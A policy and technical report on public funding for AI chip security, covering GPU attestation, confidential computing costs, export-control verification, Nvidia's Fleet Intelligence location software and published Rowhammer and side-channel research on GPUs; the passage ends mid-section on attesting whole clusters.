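# Public research funding for AI chip security: scope, priorities and the division of work

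## What does AI chip security mean, and what can research money buy?

AI chip security means protecting AI chips, the models and data on them, and any evidence the chips produce about their own use. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built to train and run machine-learning models. The best-known kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company Nvidia dominates the GPU market. Many of the field's methods come from older work on securing bank cards, phones and military electronics. The field also became a political concern after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and officials began to ask where exported chips end up.

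In Washington, the phrase often has a narrower meaning. The Chip Security Act aims to find exported chips that smugglers have diverted. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A House committee's version from March 2026, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" in its definition of a chip security mechanism, so manual inspections could qualify. Engineers use the phrase in a more technical sense that starts with the machine.

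### The parts of an AI system

A GPU package holds many arithmetic units and, next to them, a stack of very fast memory. While the chip works, the model's weights (its learned numbers) and the data have to sit in that memory unencrypted, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's H100 chip. The package also contains several small control processors that start the chip, manage it and protect its keys. They run firmware, the low-level software that the chip's designer writes and signs.

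Every AI chip depends on a host server, whose ordinary processors (CPUs) feed it programs and data over a connection called PCIe. The machine that Gu and colleagues tested had two 84-core CPUs and eight H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Faster direct links connect the GPUs to one another, and network cards and switches connect servers into a cluster. A data centre houses, powers and cools the cluster. Leading developers train on more than 100,000 H100s, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

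Different people have access to different parts of the system. The data centre's administrators control the host's operating system and can load new firmware onto the card. Its technicians can remove the card from its slot. The tenant who rents the machine controls only the software inside its own share.

### From power-on to a signed report

The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and on which every other security check depends. Nothing runs before it that could check it, so designers put its first code in read-only memory, where nobody can change it after manufacture. Secure boot extends trust outward from there: each stage verifies the digital signature on the next piece of software before letting it run. Nvidia publishes no full specification of how this works on the H100. Gu and colleagues pieced the order together from driver code, patents and a forum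 post by an Nvidia engineer:

1. Read-only code inside the GPU checks the firmware of the first internal security processor. On boards that carry a separate security controller, that controller checks it too.
2. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the customer's virtual machine (a walled-off share of the host server), passes this processor a first piece of firmware for the GPU's management processor, along with hashes and signatures. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file; change the file and the fingerprint changes.) The security processor verifies the signature and lets the code run.
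3. That code copies the main management firmware into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.
4. The GPU and the driver in the customer's virtual machine agree on a shared secret and derive from it the keys that protect traffic between them.

Secure boot keeps bad firmware off the chip, but it gives a remote customer no evidence of this. With attestation, a device provides signed evidence of its identity and the software it is running. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique key into fuses in each GPU. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and a chain of further certificates leads to Nvidia's root certificate.

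A checking program inside the customer's virtual machine checks this chain and queries an Nvidia service to find out whether the company has revoked any certificate in it. The program then requests the report, which contains 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It compares these hashes with reference values that Nvidia supplies. If any hash differs, the program determines that the GPU is not in the expected state. If all of them match, the customer can release the GPU for work.

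All of these checks depend on Nvidia, which supplies the root certificate, the revocation service and the reference values. Attestation of this kind can expose a tampered card or a dishonest cloud company, but not dishonesty by Nvidia itself. The GPU's report identifies the device, its firmware and its driver, but not the country the chip is in or the size of the job it is running.

### Three aims, three attackers

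"Secure" means little until one names the attacker, and people who fund or sell chip security have at least three different attackers in mind.

A remote thief tries to copy a model or its data by breaking in over the network or taking over the operator's software. The main defence is confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data and code during processing, even from the machine's operator. Nvidia's version is designed to protect against an attacker who can watch and alter traffic on the PCIe link or detach the card. It does not cover an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the wiring inside, which Gu and colleagues list as out of scope.

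That person is the second attacker, who either has the chip, a laboratory and plenty of time, or helped to make the chip and could have hidden a malicious circuit in it. Defences here include tamper evidence (features that show if a device has been opened) and tamper response (features that then erase its secrets or disable it). Cheap versions of hardware protection are already common. iPhones use one to block unauthorised apps, and many video games rely on a security module to stop cheating, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS adds that designers of commercial mechanisms do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with the hardware in hand. Protection that stops cheating in games may therefore not stop an intelligence service.

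Chip security has mostly protected the user from everyone else, but under the third aim the user is the possible attacker, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. For example, a regulator, or a rival government that has signed a treaty, might want to confirm where a chip is (location verification) or how large a training run it took part in (workload verification). A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function in a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that verifies or limits how the chip is used.

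This aim depends on the chip resisting tampering by whoever holds it. An owner who can read the private key out of a chip can load it onto another machine and answer an inspector's queries from there. But even a perfectly tamper-proof chip would not be enough, because someone also has to build the measuring mechanism. GPUs already contain counters that track arithmetic operations and memory traffic, for example, but the user can reset them.

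How much protection the third aim needs depends on how much the owner fears getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues:

- in a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery;
- in a covertly adversarial one, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden;
- in an openly adversarial one, they spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

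A seal that shows tampering may be enough to deter the first two groups, provided that someone inspects it, but against the third group it only provides evidence of the loss.

The aims can also conflict. Any mechanism that reports to an outsider opens a new channel out of the chip, which thieves may exploit. Critics often cite the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip of the 1990s, a telephone encryption device with a built-in back door for government agencies. Concerns about privacy and design weaknesses kept it from wide adoption.

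### A rented cluster abroad

Suppose a company headquartered in China rents a few thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, from a data centre in south-east Asia. It turns on confidential computing and checks the attestation reports before uploading its model. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this protects weights, prompts and outputs on the CPU, on the PCIe link, in GPU memory and on the links between GPUs. A thief who took over the operator's servers would get encrypted data, so the design meets the first aim.

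A US Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator can also need a licence for covered chips already on site if it starts to use them for such a customer. A department official therefore wants to know who the data centre's tenant is, how much computing it uses and whether the chips are still in the building.

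The GPUs' signed reports contain none of this information. The CPU's part of the attestation does include a hash of the software that the tenant loaded, but the hash is informative only to someone who knows which file it came from, and the tenant has no duty to explain it. The operator can't help much either, because the encryption that keeps thieves out also stops the operator from seeing the workload, and an operator with a licence problem may prefer not to discuss its customers. The official is left with contracts, invoices and site visits. The third aim fails completely, even though nobody has attacked anything and every component works as designed.

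The tenant and the cluster are invented, but a real company has faced similar suspicion. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

### What research money buys

Funders often describe progress with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a technology leaves level 1 with a peer-reviewed publication and level 3 with results that support a proof of concept. At level 4 a rough version works in the laboratory, and at level 5 a better version works in a simulated operating environment. At level 6 a high-fidelity prototype addresses all the critical problems of scale, and at level 7 the prototype moves into real operating conditions. At level 8 the product is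 finished and qualified, and at level 9 it is used successfully. NASA's criteria do not mention most of what a chip security programme pays for, so the levels below are approximate.

| What the money buys | Example in AI chip security | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | A method for estimating a chip's location from signal delays | 1–3 |
| Prototypes | A tamper-responding enclosure around a working GPU | 4–6 |
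| Open designs | Published circuits and firmware that anyone may inspect | 2–6 |
| Test facilities | A cluster that outside teams may modify and try to break | No level of their own; they help prototypes from 4 to 7 |
| Independent attacks | A team without ties to the vendor tries to extract a key | Any level, including products at 9 |
| Standards | A common format for attestation reports | Mostly 6 and above |
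| Trained people | Engineers who can both design and attack such hardware | None |

A technology readiness level (TRL) applies to a device in a particular setting. Some commercial security modules already erase their keys when someone tampers with them, so the idea is at level 9 for those modules. But much of the research on protecting hardware concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, O'Gara and colleagues note, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs an enclosure that releases heat and still keeps attackers out. For a GPU, the same idea is several levels lower. Researchers may struggle to test it there because they need the chip designers' cooperation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. That is a sensible way to reach level 4, though tests on an FPGA would reveal little about the heat and packaging of a GPU.

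The scale's second weakness for this field is that none of NASA's criteria involves an opponent trying to make the device fail. The criteria cover whether test results agree with predictions, so a product can reach level 9 with a security flaw. Independent attacks therefore deserve their own budget line. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University intercepted the commands passing between driver and GPU on an H100 in confidential mode. The system encrypted the contents of the commands but left most of the surrounding bookkeeping readable in shared memory. Someone in control of the host could follow the activity and might reorder, repeat or drop commands. The team reported its findings to Nvidia. Much of its effort went into working out how an undocumented system behaves, and an open design would have made that work unnecessary.

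The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. The programme would bring an openly designed verification processor and tamper-responding enclosure to TRL 5–6, and industry would then complete development to shared standards. The $30 million is a round estimate, and no agency has funded the proposal in response to the essay. Another IFP paper, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, proposes shared hardware test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. Longview Philanthropy, a private funder, offers $2–10 million in total for similar work in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which covers prototypes, enclosures that fit existing chips, attacks on new and existing mechanisms, and workshops.

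### Grants, contracts, prizes and factory subsidies

The legal form of the funding affects which of these things a funder gets. The first two definitions follow the U.S. Code's chapter *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021).

- A grant transfers money or something else of value for a public purpose, and the agency expects no substantial part in the work. (If it does expect one, the instrument is a cooperative agreement.)
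- A procurement contract buys goods or services for the government's own direct benefit or use.
- A prize pays whoever meets a published target, after they have met it.
- A focused research organisation (FRO) is a time-limited non-profit team with one technical goal. Marblestone and Gamick, in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, who founded the group that launches them, looked for projects needing 10–30 full-time staff, $20–50 million and three to seven years.

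Grants suit papers and doctoral students, while prizes suit attacks, because it is easy to check whether a team has obtained the key. For an integrated prototype, IFP favours an FRO or a programme modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which can run several competing teams at once. It argues that scattered academic grants would produce slow, incremental work with little relevance to leading chips. That is plausible for a device that has to combine circuits, firmware and an enclosure, but IFP is arguing for its own proposal and does not compare actual programmes. Marblestone and Gamick think that most scientific work does not need an FRO.

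Subsidies for chip factories differ from funding for security research, although announcements often put both under "chip security". The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, covers both factory incentives and research. A factory subsidy helps keep chips available if a foreign source fails. It may also lower the risk that someone hides a malicious circuit during manufacture, but making a chip in a subsidised domestic plant doesn't make it less likely to leak its cryptographic keys.

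A budget for semiconductor research may include nothing for AI chip security. In December 2024, CNAS was still urging the operator of the US National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private research consortium, to announce a programme on hardware-enabled mechanisms and invite proposals.

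## Why would chipmakers not pay for this research themselves?

Chipmakers already pay for a good deal of security research. Nvidia, for example, sells GPUs with confidential computing because customers want to protect their models and data. Public money is therefore justified only for research that companies would leave undone even though it is worth more than it costs.

Suppose a security feature would cost a chip designer $20 million to develop and bring it $12 million in extra profit, while sparing other people $30 million in expected harm. Society would gain $22 million from the feature, but the designer would lose $8 million, so it would not build it. A public contribution of a little over $8 million would make the feature profitable to build. If the extra profit were $25 million instead, the designer would build the feature anyway, and a grant would only add to its profits. The grant's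 additionality, meaning the research that happens only because of public money, would then be zero. In general, a subsidy is useful only when *b* < *c* < *b* + *e*, where *b* is the private benefit, *c* is the cost and *e* is the benefit to others.

### Why the incentive may fall short

The most familiar reason is that poor chip security harms people other than the chipmaker and its customers. If a thief copies a model, its developer loses a commercial advantage, but the thief may also use the model to attack people who had no part in buying the chips. When a chip is diverted, the vendor may lose nothing, because it has already made the sale. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).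 He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said the culprit was "our customers' customers' customer".

Nvidia says the diversion that authorities and journalists have found is insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). If so, the harm *e* is small and the argument weakens. But Nvidia's statement covers only diversion that somebody found. Governments can also push the cost of the harm back onto the vendor through investigations and licence rules, which narrows the gap without any research grant.

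Knowledge is also hard to sell. A buyer cannot value a new attack without seeing it, and after seeing it has less reason to pay. Once a team publishes an attack or an open design, every competitor can use it. Companies still do some of this research. IBM researchers helped find the weaknesses in the H100's confidential mode, and vendors pay bounties for reports of flaws. Companies also give away code that helps them sell something else, but they have much less reason to publish the designs their rivals would most like to copy.

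Buyers struggle to tell a secure chip from an insecure one, so a vendor that spends more on security may not be able to charge more for it. This applies less to the biggest buyers, which have teams to check their chips, than to a small company renting eight GPUs, which doesn't. Google, for example, remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres, according to CNAS.

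A vendor also cannot settle whether its chip is secure by testing the chip itself. Nvidia said that product security requires "independent validation" in a 2025 statement against kill switches (functions that disable a chip remotely), which Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A vendor can hire an outside laboratory, but it then chooses the laboratory, sets the scope and often controls publication. Public funding removes that conflict of interest but can create another, because a Chinese official who distrusts Nvidia's claims about an American chip is unlikely to prefer those of a Pentagon contractor. For verification between rival states, an open design that each side can attack for itself matters more than who funds the research.

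Finally, no single firm controls the whole system of chips, servers, network equipment and buildings. This is a good reason to fund standards meetings and shared tests, but the case for funding one company's components is weak. Nvidia's confidential computing already extends beyond the single chip, and computer companies have long agreed on common connections such as PCIe without research grants.

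### The odometer comparison

IFP compares today's AI market with the used-car market before the odometer. Only sellers knew how worn a car was, so buyers were reluctant to buy. Once sellers could prove the mileage, the market thrived. IFP says hardware verification would let developers prove that a model had passed a safety test, and let data centres prove that nobody had altered a customer's computing job.

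The odometer comparison explains why a market might want verification, but it is hard to reconcile with the call for public money. If buyers pay more for a car with a trustworthy reading, manufacturers have a reason to fit odometers. IFP does not say who paid to develop them. The comparison also fits some uses much better than others. A customer who wants proof that a cloud company is running the promised model resembles the car buyer. An export official who wants to know which country a chip is in is not buying anything, and the chip's owner may prefer that the official not know. Odometers also needed legal backing because sellers can wind them back, and the United States passed a federal law against this in 1972.

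IFP's stronger claim is that companies are unlikely to develop verification on their own, and even less likely to do so in time. It argues that no industry player has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives, and that private companies undersupply public goods such as cybersecurity, as the persistent costs of ransomware show. CNAS disagrees about the skills. It considers Nvidia, Intel and AMD "uniquely positioned" to do this research, and sees government-funded work as a complement for riskier ideas. Nvidia can also afford the research. It took $2.4 billion from sales of less-advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, and IFP's proposed $30 million programme would cost little more than 1 per cent of that. The remaining explanation is that companies lack the incentive, and the best available test of that is Nvidia's own location software.

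### What Nvidia built, and when

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip is operating in. The software uses the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. In its own announcement, Nvidia presented the product as an optional service that customers install to monitor power use, temperature and errors. It did not mention smuggling there, and it stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology.

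By May 2026 the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, was generally available and free to owners, operators and tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. It checks the integrity of each GPU daily or on demand, using attestation technology from Nvidia's confidential computing. Nvidia supports these checks on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets monitoring without attestation.

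On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It now described the tool as a way to verify the identity and location of chips for US export audits. The software covered over 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a single leading developer uses for training. Nvidia had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or what penalties would apply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

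Nvidia did develop location software, which counts against the blanket claim that the market will not produce such tools. Customers wanted help running large fleets of chips, and the location estimate was almost a by-product. The software was applied to smuggling only later, under heavy political pressure. Lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act, which included a location requirement, in May 2025. The timing suggests that the threat of a law influenced Nvidia, but does not prove it.

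Industry statements about what is possible also deserve some caution. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Both accounts come from interested parties, so neither is a sound basis on its own for an agency's research priorities.

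Fleet Intelligence meets the needs of an owner who wants to know where its chips are. An owner who wants to hide them has reason to leave the software off or interfere with it. Few customers will pay for a version that works against them, and some may avoid chips that have one. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and American executives say that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals (Hindustan Times, *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*). *b* may therefore be negative in this hostile case.

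### Do research subsidies add research?

Even where a gap exists, a subsidy may replace money that the company would have spent anyway. Economists test for this by comparing applicants that barely won a grant with applicants that barely lost, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

In *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (2014), Bronzini and Iachini tested whether an R&D subsidy programme in northern Italy increased firms' investment. They found no significant increase for the firms as a whole. Small firms raised their investment by roughly the amount of the subsidy, while larger firms did not seem to invest more because of it.

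Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) used the same approach to study small American companies that had applied to the Department of Energy for grants. An early award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent. In Howell's view, the money paid for prototypes that showed investors whether the technology worked. Later awards of about $1 million had no such effect on venture funding.

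Results for defence research are more favourable to large programmes. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen studied industries across rich countries, along with French firms. They estimated the effect of public funding from changes in defence research budgets, which often follow political and military events rather than an industry's prospects. On average, a 10 per cent rise in publicly funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent rise in privately funded research.

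None of these studies concerns chip security, and an average across whole industries is weak evidence about a single $30 million programme. But the Italian result is a reason to be wary of grants to a company of Nvidia's size for work already on its product plan. The case for grants is stronger for small companies that need a first prototype. Grants to university laboratories and non-profit teams may also lead to much more research, because these groups have no chip sales to pay for it, but the studies do not test this directly.

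### Remedies other than grants

A grant funds research whether or not anyone adopts the results. Other policies give companies a reason to adopt the results, and sometimes to do the research themselves.

| Remedy | It beats a grant when | It works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The technology exists but vendors or owners do not want it | Nobody knows how to build it, or the law accepts a weak substitute |
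| Conditional export licence | Sellers badly want access to a market | Officials cannot tell a strong feature from a weak one |
| Procurement rule | The government is a large customer | Private buyers dominate the market |
| Liability | A court can trace harm to a flaw that the vendor could have fixed | The theft leaves no trace, or the damage exceeds what the vendor can pay |
| Purchase commitment | Buyers can specify and test the product in advance | The aim is to resist attacks that nobody has invented yet |

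Basic location checks are a good candidate for a legal requirement. Foster's account suggests that Nvidia can provide them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that checks based on signals from the chip were the cheapest option, according to Infobae. The wording of the law matters, though, because the Act as drafted would also accept inspections or companies' own declarations. In one case that CNAS describes, a smuggler installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

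Export licences can create demand for chip security where there was none. CNAS proposes exempting chips with defined security features from new export restrictions. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia, who said his company would adopt the Fleet Intelligence software if promising to do so helped to win approval. This is only one executive's remark, but it shows how the need for a licence can give a customer a reason to adopt the software.

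Procurement rules have long required American federal agencies to buy cryptographic modules that have passed tests at accredited laboratories, and vendors pay for the tests. This works for a fixed list of requirements, but it gives a laboratory little reason to spend six months looking for an attack the list doesn't cover.

### A test for public funding

These arguments lead to four questions about any proposed project:

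1. Is there no adequate buyer? A vendor, cloud company or model developer might pay for the result, but only in a form that omits what the public needs.
2. Can others use the results? A published method can help every vendor, while a secret improvement to one product cannot.
3. Does the result need independence from the vendor?
4. Will it arrive in time to affect chips that matter?

Research should not receive a grant if a buyer would pay enough to fund it, or if it has no realistic chance of finishing in time to be useful. If only one company could use the result, the government should buy the product if it needs it rather than subsidise the research. Whether the work needs to be independent of chipmakers mostly determines who should do it.

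Faster encryption between chips is a weak candidate for public funding because chipmakers have commercial reasons to develop it themselves. If encryption slows a cluster of 10,000 GPUs by 5 per cent, its operator loses the work of 500 GPUs. Large customers can measure that loss and will pay to avoid it, and the vendor can put an improvement into its next product. Much of the benefit would also be limited to one company's proprietary links. An agency could reasonably pay outsiders to check that a faster design is still secure, or to develop an open method for chips from several vendors.

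An independent attack laboratory passes all four parts. Vendors and cloud companies do pay for attack testing, but they can keep the results private, and an agency deciding whether to rely on attestation needs results that the vendor did not select. Test methods carry over from one chip to the next. Results can also arrive within months and apply to hardware already in use. Some flaws can be fixed in firmware, and for the rest, officials at least learn not to trust the mechanism. Publication can also help attackers, so the laboratory would need to warn vendors first and give them a fixed period to respond, which they should not be able to extend indefinitely.

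It is less clear whether chipmakers would fund a tamper-responsive enclosure themselves. A developer that puts valuable models in a foreign data centre might pay for one, but an operator has reason to dislike it, because it complicates repairs and a false alarm could disable an expensive machine. An owner whom the enclosure is meant to restrain will not pay for it. Others could use an open design, and outsiders would have to try to break it before anyone trusted it.

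IFP argues that the research is urgent because data centres built over the next few years will hold most of the future's AI hardware. Its three-year programme would end with a prototype, so if it started in early 2027, it would miss much of that construction. An enclosure that fits around chips already in service would avoid part of this delay. An agency that funds one should also decide, before the prototype is ready, which licence or purchasing rule would give operators a reason to install it.

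## What is unsolved in protecting models and data from remote attackers?

A remote attacker has no physical access to the hardware, but may break in over a network or rent a share of the same machine. Confidential computing, the main defence, now protects a model's weights along most of their path through a single server. It helps much less when the weights move between servers or when the attacker gets into the customer's own software.

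### The route the weights take

Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights in encrypted files at a cloud company. To run the model, the developer starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the cloud company's software never holds. Once the attestation checks succeed, the developer's key server releases the files' decryption key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs.

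| Where the weights are | What protects them | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The developer's own encryption | The key server and the staff accounts that control it |
| Host memory | The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory | Everything, if an attacker gets inside the virtual machine |
| PCIe link to the GPU | Encryption and tamper checks on the contents | Timing, transfer sizes and some of the command bookkeeping |
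| GPU memory | A firewall that shuts out the host | Unencrypted weights, if the firewall fails or hostile code runs on the same GPU |
| Links between GPUs in a server | Encryption, on Blackwell GPUs | The volume and timing of traffic |
| Network between servers | Encryption by software on the CPUs | Little, but the fastest kind of transfer stops working |

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too, but it took the security guarantee as given and measured only the effect on performance. It is safer to assume, as Gu and colleagues do, that the weights are in plaintext there.

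The firewall therefore matters a great deal. To test it on an H100, Gu and colleagues read the entire 16-megabyte control-register space that a host can address. In normal mode, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 locations, in confidential mode. Nvidia does not document what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether those 1,042 are harmless.

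A remote attacker's easiest way in may be the virtual machine. Someone who exploits a bug in the model-serving software, or steals an administrator's login, gets inside the encrypted environment and sees what the developer sees. Researchers have also found flaws in both AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. The GPU relies on the virtual machine for its configuration, so compromising the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

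### What the protection costs

Studies measure the slowdown from confidential computing in ways that are easy to confuse. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that throughput drops by 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two language models, but it divides the loss by the lower, confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 per cent. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports normal throughput 45–70 per cent above confidential throughput, which is a loss of 31–41 per cent from normal throughput. The table presents the results of both papers and the Blackwell benchmark on the same basis.

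| Hardware | Workload | Normal output lost |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Serving Mistral-7B | 15% |
| One H100 | Serving Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| One H100 | Serving several models, swapping them in and out of memory | 31–41% |
| One B200 (Blackwell) | Serving Qwen3-8B with unmodified software | 34–39% |
| One B200 | Serving Qwen2.5-72B with patched software | About 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
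| Four B200s | Serving MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | Serving MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | The same model, with short answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit arithmetic | 12% |
| Eight B200s | Training the same model in 8-bit arithmetic | 19% |

Much of the spread comes from software. The CPU sends the GPU a command for each piece of work, and on one B200 each command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45. A popular serving program issued about 185 commands for each round of output, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5. In a synthetic test, recording all the commands in advance and sending them as one batch cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. The 34–39 per cent loss has a related cause. Confidential mode made the GPU wait while each result travelled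 back to the CPU, and a patch let it keep working during the transfer.

Loading a model is also slower in confidential mode. The benchmark measured transfers from host to GPU at 51.6 gigabytes per second in normal mode and at 3.5 to 10 in confidential mode, depending on the test. At those speeds, loading 80 gigabytes of weights takes under two seconds in normal mode and between 8 and 23 seconds in confidential mode. The delay matters little if a server loads a model once, but it recurs every time a server swaps models.

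Employees of the company Confidential.ai wrote the benchmark, and its lowest figures depend on patches that common serving programs do not yet include. The unpatched results are unflattering enough to make the comparison credible, but someone outside the company should repeat it.

Losing 5 per cent of throughput on 10,000 chips is equivalent to losing the output of 500. To restore the original output, the operator would need to buy about 526 more, because the new chips are slower too (10,000 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 10,526). If "5 per cent slower" means that each job takes 5 per cent longer, the loss is 4.8 per cent (1 − 1/1.05), or the output of 476 chips. The 12 per cent loss in 16-bit training would be equivalent to losing about 1,200 chips, but this is only a rough guide because the benchmark used one server and a large training run also sends traffic between servers.

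### Side channels and memory faults

When tenants share a GPU, one can learn another's secrets through side channels such as timing. A tenant can also cause a memory fault that changes data it has no permission to access.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attacks in which researchers used GPU side channels to recover screen pixels and model parameters. Most such attacks need hostile code on the victim's GPU, so a customer can avoid them by renting whole GPUs, but other leaks remain. Gu and colleagues timed thousands of transfers between the driver and the H100's management processor, and found that 4,096-byte transfers took visibly longer than small ones. An observer on the host could use this difference to estimate how much data was moving, which is far less revealing than reading the weights. Nvidia disables fine-grained timing and profiling tools in confidential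 mode so that they cannot leak protected data.

The evidence on memory faults is more alarming, but so far it concerns a different class of GPU. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025), by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar at the University of Toronto, demonstrated this on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. One flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 1 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*. Nvidia urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the card can repair one flipped bit and detect two.

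A year later the Toronto group got past that defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues produced far more bit flips on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour. They also took control of the host computer from an ordinary user's program. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this takeover for all four cards. However, Lin and colleagues tested it with ECC on only on the A6000, because the cloud company that supplied the other three did not let them turn ECC on.

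The group told Nvidia in April 2026, and Nvidia published guidance in August. A notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, relays Nvidia's advice to combine ECC with an IOMMU (a host feature that limits which memory a device can reach), watch the error counts, and use data-centre products where security matters most. According to Nvidia, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover. That fits most of the errors that Lin and colleagues exploited, but one rarer error, which ECC "repaired" to a wrong value without raising an alarm, let them take over the host with the IOMMU on.

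None of this shows that an attacker could do the same to an H100 or a B200. Those chips use a different kind of memory, HBM, and Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the HBM cards they tested. But they warn that newer GPUs rely on error correction of similar strength, so an attacker who found a way to flip several bits at once might succeed there too.

The attacks are mature, since they work on products that people can buy, but the defences are less developed. Stronger error correction and counters that track heavily used memory rows exist for CPU memory, but Lin and colleagues say that nobody has explored their overheads on GPUs. They are therefore at about TRL 3 or 4 for this use. A funded project would have to test many samples of current data-centre GPUs, in confidential mode, and report the tests that find no flaw as well as those that do. If it proposed a defence, it would have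 to show that known attacks stop working and state how much the defence reduces usable memory and speed. The ECC on existing workstation cards already takes 6.25 per cent of memory and slows them by up to 10 per cent. For side channels, it would be useful to report how many bits of a prompt or a weight an attacker recovers per hour, before and after the fix.

### Attesting a whole cluster

An Nvidia attestation report covers one GPU. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs, with eight GPUs and two CPUs per server, also contains 1,250 servers, 2,500 CPUs and many network cards and switches. A developer about to upload a model needs evidence about all of them and how they are connected.

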